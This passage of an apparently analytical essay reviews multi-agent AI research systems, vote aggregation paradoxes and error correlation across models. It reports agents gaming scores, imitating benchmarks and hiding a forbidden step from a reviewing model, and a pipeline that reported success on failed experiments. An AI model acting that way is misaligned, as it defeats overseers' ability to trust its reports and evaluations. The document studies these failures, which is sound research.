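Novikov and colleagues never removed the evaluator, without which the loop would have no basis for selection. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) came closer with an experiment on problems from five domains. Hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the scaffold still chose the best earlier programs for the prompt, but performance collapsed when the model saw the scores and the programs were chosen at random. At least in that experiment, the evaluator mattered mainly because its scores guided selection,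 which ordinary code carries out. A model can apparently help to raise a score it never sees. The good programs in its prompt still give it some information about the aim, but much of what directs the system toward that aim is outside the model.

Other researchers have found less need for elaborate machinery. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind. They used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A sequential method did so on six. This method shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round. (ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck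 may have affected some results.)

The sequential method's success is hard to reconcile with the collapse in *DeltaEvolve*, since both used randomly chosen examples. However, the sequential method drew only on the previous round's working programs, while the version that collapsed drew on the whole history. The problems also differed. More elaborate systems sometimes need fewer evaluations. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many as the full system to reach the same result on one circle-packing problem.

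Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem mattered more. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all their own methods had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they restated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. In these cases, people chose the aim and greatly influenced how the systems pursued it.

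Information from the literature can also help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested an evolutionary loop with and without a research step. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the initial program scored 0.791. The loop reached 0.797 without the research step and 0.815 with it.

### Choosing experiments as a separate job

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one function by holding the rest of the system fixed. The model under test, the Researcher, proposes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Other models check the messages between the two and answer the Researcher's questions about progress. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data, and each run has 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

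Twenty-four human experts also worked through the same Coder, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that reaches the baseline score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03.

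Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models can predict an experiment's score before it runs. The models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on the study's scale, and randomness in training and scoring made an error below about 0.211 impossible. The models closed about half of the gap between those two figures, so a Researcher still has to run the experiment to learn the rest.

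In another test, the experimenters withheld the scoring function on four tasks, which comes closer than the AlphaEvolve tests to removing the evaluator. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The models could thus build a measure of progress towards an aim that the experimenters had only described.

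To check their method, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, writing code, running it and reading the logs. This result is the most useful one for comparing the system with its components. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 when it acted as the Researcher and worked through the Coder. Dividing the work roughly doubled the cost, from $101 to $190 per run. The ratio of the two multipliers was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so either arrangement could still have a moderate advantage. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but checked its score about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to respond to random variation in the scores.

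*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) obtained a similar result without a fixed division between choosing and coding. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed follow-up experiments, alone or in teams. Teams cost more and did not clearly improve the overall quality of the proposals. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, and other models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The study did not show that choosing experiments by the agents' own rankings was better than picking the one they had written first.

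### Several researchers with a shared noticeboard

A group can also consist of generalists that work in parallel. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built such a group at Anthropic to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Four agents first survey the literature. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then propose and test training methods and post the results to a shared forum and leaderboard. Each cycle starts a fresh session that continues from a file of earlier attempts, as the shop's loop did from its log.

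A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5. The researchers try to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They never see the test examples. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a further benchmark that the researchers had not known about.

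After an average of 6.4 hours, the best automated methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans submitted ideas. The comparison is uneven because the 28 people had up to eight hours to devise an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison with humans can't show whether five agents that share a forum do better than one agent with the same total budget. There was little sign that the group helped by widening the range of ideas, because the variety of methods declined slightly while the scores kept rising.

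Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewing model. These agents pursued the score instead of what it was meant to measure. Individual agents can do this, so the cheating isn't evidence of a tendency that exists only in the group.

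Public benchmarks make it fairly easy to tell whether a method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is harder to judge. On vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise, automated research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. This group's success on well-measured failures is weak evidence that it would do well on such tasks.

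### Four attempts at a whole paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to turn each of four machine learning ideas into a finished paper. Six modules, running mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, made revisions and outlined the paper. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. The modules communicated through files in a shared folder. Three of the four attempts failed.

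The first was about artificial agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The system kept installing an outdated version of the game software, even after instructions to use another. It also tried to fit the entire experiment into one file and produced a simplified prototype.

The second was meant to combine a model of an unpredictable environment with a method for searching through possible plans. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps, so Claude Code replaced the search method, which was the main idea, with something simpler. The system ran its test only once, and the test was too easy to show whether the new method was better than the baseline, because both avoided nearly every disaster in a simple game.

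In the third, the plan called for training on a fixed set of recorded data, but the baseline method has to learn by interacting with its environment. When the code for that baseline then produced an error, the system made one simplification after another instead of finding the cause.

The fourth attempt tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and found that the method had a basic weakness. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system. People still had to notice that some of the output was unusable, and they helped to edit the text and tone down its claims.

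Some of these errors came from the hand-offs between modules. The system repeatedly reported success when experiments had clearly failed, and Trehan and Chopra traced this to evaluations based on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. The data processing inequality applies here too, since a report can't contain more information about an experiment than the logs behind it, and it may omit signs of failure. But separate evaluation also helped in the second attempt, when the evaluating module detected both the change of method and the uninformative test. Trehan and Chopra didn't test versions of the system with parts removed, so their results can't show whether six modules did better or worse than Claude Code would have done alone.

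### Testing the word "emergent"

The word "emergent" has several meanings in this field. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applies it to abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) also finds it used for skills that models were never specifically trained for, and for internal "world models" that arise from learning to predict text. All these uses concern what happens inside one model. Boiko and colleagues used the word differently when they wrote in their later paper that Coscientist's capabilities "emerge when LLMs gain access to relevant research tools". Their claim is about tools, and one model with the same tools might have the same capabilities.

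A system's capability would be emergent in the sense that matters here if it exceeded all three component baselines. The experiments above each cover only some of them:

| Full version | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist's Web searcher | Single call | Better on most of the difficult compounds, worse on two common ones |
| AlphaEvolve | Pooled copies, with the evaluator choosing the best | Better on both problems tested |
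| ShinkaEvolve | Pooled copies, with the evaluator choosing the best | Baseline as good or better on 4 of 9 problems |
| Researcher and Coder in TasteVal | Solo loop | No detectable difference, at about twice the cost |
| Teams in rTaste | The same models working alone | No clear overall gain, at higher cost |

AlphaEvolve is the strongest case, but Novikov and colleagues did not compare it with a single capable coding agent that repeatedly improves its own program using the same evaluator. The gain over pooled copies may come from repeated testing and revision, which a single model can also do. None of these results clearly shows a group outperforming the same model testing and revising its work alone with the same tools and budget.

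These results also all concern capability. In each system, a person chose the outcome to pursue, through an evaluator, a benchmark or a request for a treatment. When Claude Code abandoned the planned search method, the system moved away from its stated aim, but one model made that change. A system's ability to discover a drug or a faster algorithm doesn't show that it has an aim its components lack.

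### A gap that depends on the date

Many of the modules of 2023 compensated for a single model's limits. Coscientist's documentation module had to select extracts because the preprint's version could pass the Planner at most 7,800 tokens (fragments of text) from a manual. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs* describes how another chemistry team divided its work between seven AI assistants, with jobs such as reviewing literature, writing code and interpreting data. All seven ran on GPT-4, so their specialisation came from their instructions and tools.

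Newer systems often give the whole job to one agent. *OpenScientist* runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code, with a library of instructions for tasks such as statistical analysis and literature searches. The agent works through ten research cycles by default and chooses which instructions to use as the investigation develops. Each automated researcher at Anthropic likewise searches the literature, proposes a method, writes the code and responds to the results. Only months earlier, Trehan and Chopra had divided similar work among six modules and a coding agent, using models from 2025.

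TasteVal gives some idea of how much the component models have changed. With the same Coder, the compute multiplier was about 85 times as high with Opus 5.5 (2026) as the Researcher as it was with GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 had a simpler set of actions to choose from, but most of the improvement must have come from the Researcher model. A system that had to compensate for GPT-4's weaknesses in 2023 could therefore show a large advantage over its component, while the same arrangement built around Opus 5.5 might show none. Any report of a measured gap between a system and its components needs to include the date and the names of the models.

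Some reasons for using separate parts apply however capable the models are. Anthropic's automated researchers could probably score their own methods, but Chen and colleagues had a separate evaluator do this and used other models to inspect the code. They also used the operating system to block the automated researchers' access to the held-out test data. A more capable automated researcher might also be better at finding ways to cheat, so these separations could matter more as models improve.

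## Why consistent members can form an inconsistent group

Several of these research systems used one model to check another's work. A panel of models could also do this checking and settle disagreements by voting, but the results of votes on linked questions can contradict each other. Suppose three reviewer models read a paper and answer three questions: is the method sound, are the data sound, and does the result stand? All three apply the rule that the result stands if and only if the method and the data are both sound.

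| | Method sound? | Data sound? | Result stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts the method and the data while rejecting the result. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. It arises because different reviewers make up the two majorities. Reviewers 1 and 2 support the method, Reviewers 1 and 3 support the data, and only Reviewer 1 supports both.

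Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, traces interest in the problem to Kornhauser and Sager's work on courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a starker example. Three workers who co-own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

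The dilemma needs at least three linked questions. Any two majorities on the same panel share at least one reviewer, who accepts both majority answers. If that reviewer is consistent, the two answers can't contradict each other. Three majorities may have no reviewer in common, so their answers can be inconsistent when taken together. Grandi (2018) proves the general result in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*. Majority voting by consistent members always gives consistent answers if and only if the links between the questions can be written as conditions that each involve at most two questions.

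How often the dilemma occurs depends on how much the reviewers disagree. If each of three reviewers is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of answers, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 possible combinations produce a contradiction, or about 9%. The figure rises with more reviewers and approaches 25% for very large panels. Real panels are less random. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) cites an estimate by Kohli that nine model judges on one panel supplied about as much information as two independent votes. Such a panel would probably produce contradictions less often because its members disagree less.

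### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a better voting rule could avoid the problem. They proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which members hold an opinion, only how many.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and the same pattern of support produces the same answer whatever the claim is.
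- Collective rationality: the group accepts every claim or its opposite (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts (deductive closure).

The table of reviewers is nearly enough to prove this. Consider the claims "the method is sound", "the data are sound" and "the result does not stand". Each has the support of two of the three reviewers, so anonymity and systematicity require the rule to accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that the result stands, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the result stands, since it rejected the opposite claim. But this implies that the method is sound, which the rule did not accept.

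The argument also works for larger odd-numbered panels. We can add reviewers in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims. An even-numbered panel can split equally over the result, in which case the rule must accept both sides or neither. The proof doesn't depend on how much support a rule requires, so it also covers rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and rules that let a minority win.

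### What each way out gives up

A panel can escape by dropping one of the conditions. Five ways of doing so give different verdicts on the same paper:

| Way out | Verdict of the panel | Condition dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises only | Method and data sound, result stands | Systematicity |
| Decide in a fixed order, with the result first and the data last | Result fails, method sound, data unsound | Systematicity |
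| Choose the nearest consistent set | A tie between the three reviewers' own sets | Systematicity |
| Let one member decide | That reviewer's answers | Anonymity |
| Require more than two-thirds support | No verdict on any question | Completeness |

Voting on the premises gives the panel reasons for its verdict, but it can override even a unanimous view of the conclusion. Under this method, the workers would give up a pay rise that all three want to keep. Someone also has to decide which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this. For example, a reviewer who knows that three laboratories failed to reproduce a result may reasonably start from that fact and infer that something is wrong with the data.

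If the panel votes in a fixed order, it accepts whatever its earlier answers imply about the remaining question. If it votes on the method and then the data, the result stands. If it votes on the result and then the method, it must conclude that the data are unsound, although two of the three reviewers think they are fine. If it votes on the result and then the data, it must conclude that the method is unsound instead. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among three verdicts without changing any votes.

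The nearest consistent set is the one that disagrees with the reviewers on the fewest answers. Accepting everything matches all of Reviewer 1's answers but differs from each of the other two reviewers on two answers, which makes four disagreements. The sets held by Reviewers 2 and 3 also have four each, and rejecting everything has five, so the panel needs a way to break the three-way tie. These methods come from belief merging, the study of how to combine conflicting sources of information into one consistent set, as *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains. Slavkovik warns that aggregating judgments takes a lot of computation in general, but comparing only four sets takes very little.

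If one member decides, the panel is as consistent as that member, and the others become advisers. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which this member decides only when the panel's votes are inconsistent, and the others can appeal.

The two-thirds threshold works because each accepted claim has fewer than a third of the members against it, which leaves at least one member who accepts all three. On a panel of three, the threshold requires unanimity, so the panel will often reach no decision.

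Another option is to give every reviewer a veto, so that the panel accepts a claim only if all of them do and otherwise rejects it. The panel then consistently rejects the method, the data and the result, although most reviewers approve of the first two. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) examines rules that treat each question separately. It shows that, for questions of this form, apart from trivial rules that always give the same answer to some question, the only such rules that never produce contradictions are oligarchies, in which the group says yes only when every member of a fixed subgroup does. Allowing a very small rate of contradictions adds only rules that behave almost like oligarchies.

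Finally, the panel may be consistent because its members' opinions happen to follow a certain order. Suppose the reviewers can stand in a row so that the supporters of each claim are all at one end. The middle reviewer is then in the majority on every question, so the panel adopts that reviewer's consistent set of answers. Discussion might produce such an order, or full agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of models the initial answers of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle. In the two closest comparisons, the models reached full consensus about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did, but their consensus wasn't a reliable sign that the group was right. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found that when models discussed questions about values, their views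 became more dispersed. Discussion therefore doesn't reliably prevent inconsistency, and even when the models agree, their answer may be wrong.

### The same problem with estimates

Many systems combine numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that this can also produce an inconsistent result. In their example, three economists estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each economist's total equals the product of the other two figures. The median total is €2,900 billion, but the product of the other two medians is €2,756 billion.

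Smaller numbers make it easier to see what goes wrong. Three models estimate how long a set of experiments will take:

| | Experiments | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Model C | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Every model's total is correct, but the medians are inconsistent, because four experiments of four hours take 16 hours, not 20. The averages are inconsistent too, because five experiments of five hours take 25 hours, which is not the average total. The medians come from different models, so they need not fit together. The averages don't fit because the third column is the product of the other two. If it were their sum, the averages would be consistent, though the medians still might not be.

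Dietrich and List prove a new impossibility theorem for this case. It applies whenever three or more variables constrain each other in a way that doesn't reduce to constraints between pairs. Four of its conditions are hard to give up:

- The rule accepts any consistent estimates.
- It returns consistent estimates.
- It treats the members equally.
- It is neutral, so if the group splits into two camps that each back one complete set of estimates, the same camp would still win if the two camps swapped sets.

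The other two conditions are easier to question. Issuewise independence means that the group's estimate for each variable depends only on the members' estimates for that variable. Reinforcement monotonicity means that the group's estimates don't change when a member adopts them. Averaging fails this condition. If half the members estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15, but it rises when a member moves from 10 to 15.

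Dietrich and List show that a rule must satisfy both of these conditions to prevent manipulation, which is the reason for keeping them. For example, a member who thinks an average is too low can raise it by exaggerating, but exaggerating doesn't help with a median. No rule can therefore satisfy the first four conditions and also prevent manipulation. This could matter when one component of a system has a stake in the answer, such as a proposer that estimates the cost of its own plan.

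The premise method also works for numbers. If the system multiplies the medians of the first two columns, it gets 16 hours. But it could instead start from the number of experiments and the total, which gives 20 ÷ 4 = 5 hours per experiment. The first choice seems natural for a simple schedule, but there may be no natural choice of premises when the variables all influence each other, as in an economy or the climate.

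### When the group's view is not its members' view

List and Pettit use these results in their theory of group agents. A group with a purpose can't decide each question independently, because its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide now. They describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party won't borrow and a majority opposes the spending cuts, it has to override that majority or go back on an earlier promise.

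A group that keeps itself consistent must therefore sometimes hold a view that its members' votes on that question do not support. List and Pettit (2008) discuss this in *Group agency and supervenience*. A group's views supervene on its members' contributions if the group's views can't differ unless something about those contributions differs too. List and Pettit argue that a rational group's view on one question can't in general depend only on its members' views on that question, and has to depend on their views across many questions. For example, someone who knew only that two of the three reviewers rejected the result would not know whether the panel accepted it.

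*Group agency and supervenience* holds that group agency is "nothing mysterious" and stops short of claiming that a group is something over and above its members. List and Pettit later argued, however, that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this doesn't follow from the gap between the group's beliefs and its members' beliefs. The reviewer example supports this reply, because anyone with all nine votes and the voting rule can work out the panel's verdict. The verdict is a very mild case of weak emergence, and it seems surprising when one looks at one column of the table instead of all three.

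### A view is not an aim

The theory answers only part of the question about AI systems. On List's definition, as Fourie reports it, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on them. The review panel clearly has only the first. Its view of a paper can be one that most of its members reject, but the voting rule doesn't give it an outcome to pursue.

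The workers come closer to forming a group with an aim that none of them has, because they are voting on an action. If they vote on the premises, they buy a guard that none of them would have bought. But all three share a standard, which is to give up the money if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. They disagree only about the facts. The group applies that standard to a combination of factual judgments that no worker holds, so it reaches a different decision without acquiring a new aim. In an AI system, the designer would also usually be the one who decides to have the models vote on premises.

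Majority voting can also leave a group without a steady aim. Suppose three models are improving a program. One ranks speed first, then clarity, then low memory use. Another ranks clarity first, then low memory use, then speed. The third ranks low memory use first, then speed, then clarity. Two of the three prefer speed to clarity, two prefer clarity to low memory use, and two prefer low memory use to speed. If the system always moved to whatever the majority preferred, it would cycle endlessly among the three goals, even though every model has a fixed ranking. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Grandi shows that it has the same logical structure as the discursive dilemma.

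Such cycles can be common when the criteria conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and running time as voters ranking several language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard test. The search covered many combinations in each subject, and one cycle was enough to count. But a single model can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews evidence that this is common, especially among weaker models. A cycle in a system's preferences may therefore come from one of its components rather than from the voting, so each component also needs to be tested alone for cycles.

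### Which parts of a system keep it consistent

According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems of several models settle on an answer by majority vote, a judge or consensus. None of these methods can produce a discursive dilemma when there is only one question. The risk appears when a system answers several linked questions, and the parts of the system that deal with this risk correspond fairly closely to the ways out of the dilemma.

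In a system with a final editor model, the editor decides the system's answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes one such editor, a "representative agent" prompted to turn all the other agents' responses into "a single, coherent conclusion". The system's consistency then depends on one call to one model. If the system's final view differs from every other member's, the obvious explanation is that the editor formed that view by itself.

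A shared record can replace a fixed order, because later decisions have to fit what is already in the record. The log in the shop's loop did this by carrying the judge's verdicts into the next cycle. But a record helps only if something makes the components respect it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested a team of a planner, an executor and a verifier with a shared limit of 20 commands. Each command seemed justified, but the team broke the limit in all five runs. It still did so in four out of five runs when the agents could see the running total, but in none when the scaffold refused the 21st command. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the difference between showing the total and enforcing the limit is large.

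A consistency check can find a contradiction and repair it, sometimes by moving to the nearest consistent set. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash badly with the rest. A solver is a program that searches for assignments satisfying logical constraints. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a solver to send the agent an explanation of the contradiction, so that the agent can revise its own beliefs.

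The check has to cover all the linked answers at once. On the review panel, "the method is sound" and "the data are sound" are each compatible with "the result does not stand", so a program that compared the verdicts two at a time would find nothing wrong. Heng found the same weakness in tasks where agents matched terms from different vocabularies. In 9 of 40 tasks, the matches together broke a rule that each term must have a unique counterpart. The pairwise check never detected this. A check of the whole network removed all nine conflicts but made the matches somewhat worse.

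### The closest test on language models

No published experiment appears to test the discursive dilemma itself on language models, by having several models judge the same premises and conclusion and taking a vote on each. The closest is *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), which divides linked questions between models. Each model gives a probability for its own question without seeing the others. In one example, four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The sectors covered every possibility, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.5.

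Kotawala measures such failures by the distance from the combined answers to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. In this example, taking 0.375 off each of the four answers removes the excess of 1.5, so the distance is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75. Across 1,876 sets of questions and four models, between 33% and 94% of the combined answers were inconsistent, depending on the case.

Three repairs that relied on language models failed to remove the inconsistency or made it worse: letting the models look up information, telling them how the questions were linked, and asking another model to combine the answers. The last failure suggests that adding a final editor may not reliably fix the problem. An ordinary calculation that moved the answers to the nearest consistent set worked. Asking every model every question and averaging their answers would also work if each model's own answers were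 consistent, because the averages would still satisfy the laws of probability used here. However, this would multiply the number of answers the system has to collect by the number of models.

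## Whether a system keeps to one aim over many steps

A system whose judgments all agree at one moment can still stray from its aim over a long task, because small error rates compound. A component that is right 99% of the time finishes 1,000 dependent steps without error only about 0.004% of the time (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). A component that errs once in 10,000 steps finishes 1,000 steps without error about 90% of the time but has practically no chance of finishing a million.

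Steps are dependent in this sense if one mistake ruins everything that follows. But in many real tasks, a failed test or an odd result reveals the mistake in time to fix it. The figures describe the worst case, but they show why a long-running system needs some way to correct errors.

### Voting at every step

One way is to ask for several answers at each step and act only when one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, a model gives the right one with probability p, and its errors are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

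1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To see why, take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. In this mirror image, the wrong answer wins. The original run has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning run has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins. For p = 0.99, the results are:

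| Lead required (k) | Chance of error at one step | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

If the winning answer must lead by four votes instead of three, the system makes about one more call per step and almost certainly succeeds, where it would otherwise probably fail. But the system has to vote often. If each answer covered 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the system would have to collect a huge number of answers before the right one could win.

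### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this rule on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The discs start stacked on the left-hand peg of three, largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models could write out full solutions for up to five or six discs, but failed almost completely beyond that.

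Their system, MAKER, uses separate calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each prompt contains the position of the discs, the previous move and a procedure. If the smallest disc did not move last time, the model should move it one peg clockwise (left to middle, middle to right, right to left). Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold puts into the next prompt. The scaffold collects answers until one leads by three votes. It also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER made every move correctly.

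People supplied the procedure, the division into single moves and the checks on format in advance. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between having the insight to make a plan and executing it, and they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They call their result a "multi-agent advantage", but the single agent they have in mind writes out the whole solution in one go. All of MAKER's calls use the same model, so it could equally be described as one model run in a loop, with voting among its answers.

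The success also depended on errors being nearly independent. In a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong in both of two separate runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and one step needed 18 votes. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors.

### When copies make the same mistakes

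If three models are each right with probability p = 0.8 and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 89.6%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single model.

Over a long task, a few confusing steps can do far more damage than the average error rate suggests. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on nearly every step, but on one step in 10,000 something in the prompt misleads it, and it is right only 40% of the time. A million-step task contains about 100 such steps. On each of them, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers this to 16%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which influences shared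 by the voters make each one more likely to be wrong than right.

A standard formula estimates that a panel of n voters is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters, where r is the average correlation between their errors. The earlier estimate that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes comes from this formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. At that correlation, a panel of similar models could not be worth more than about 2.6 independent voters, however many models it had. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

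Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guesses would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, the votes of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were together equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes.

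Components that pass work to each other can share weaknesses. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Using two different models reduced this overlap, but using models from different companies did not detectably reduce it further.

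Copies also often make the same choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all using the same model, that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When another group of agents had to make something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Such conformity can cause problems. Agents that shared a limited job queue all flooded it with requests, and in one run the queue accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

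Each agent could have made the same choice alone, even though eighteen identical choices could look from outside like the work of one agent with a plan. Pooling the choices of copies that never communicated would therefore probably show the same pattern. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

### Reliability is not an aim

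MAKER also shows that a system can complete an enormous task without being directed towards the task's outcome. With only two discs, its procedure moves the small disc to the middle peg, the large disc to the right peg, and then the small disc on top of the large one. If someone put the large disc back on the left peg after the second move, a person trying to solve the puzzle would move it to the right again.

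The procedure instead sends the small disc to the right, so the large disc has to go to the middle. The small disc then moves to the left, the large disc to the right, the small disc to the middle and the large disc to the left. Both discs are now back where they were six moves earlier, and the cycle repeats forever. Voting would only make the system follow the procedure more faithfully. (MAKER's prompts also state the goal of the puzzle, so a model might notice the problem and depart from the procedure, but the experiment did not test this.)

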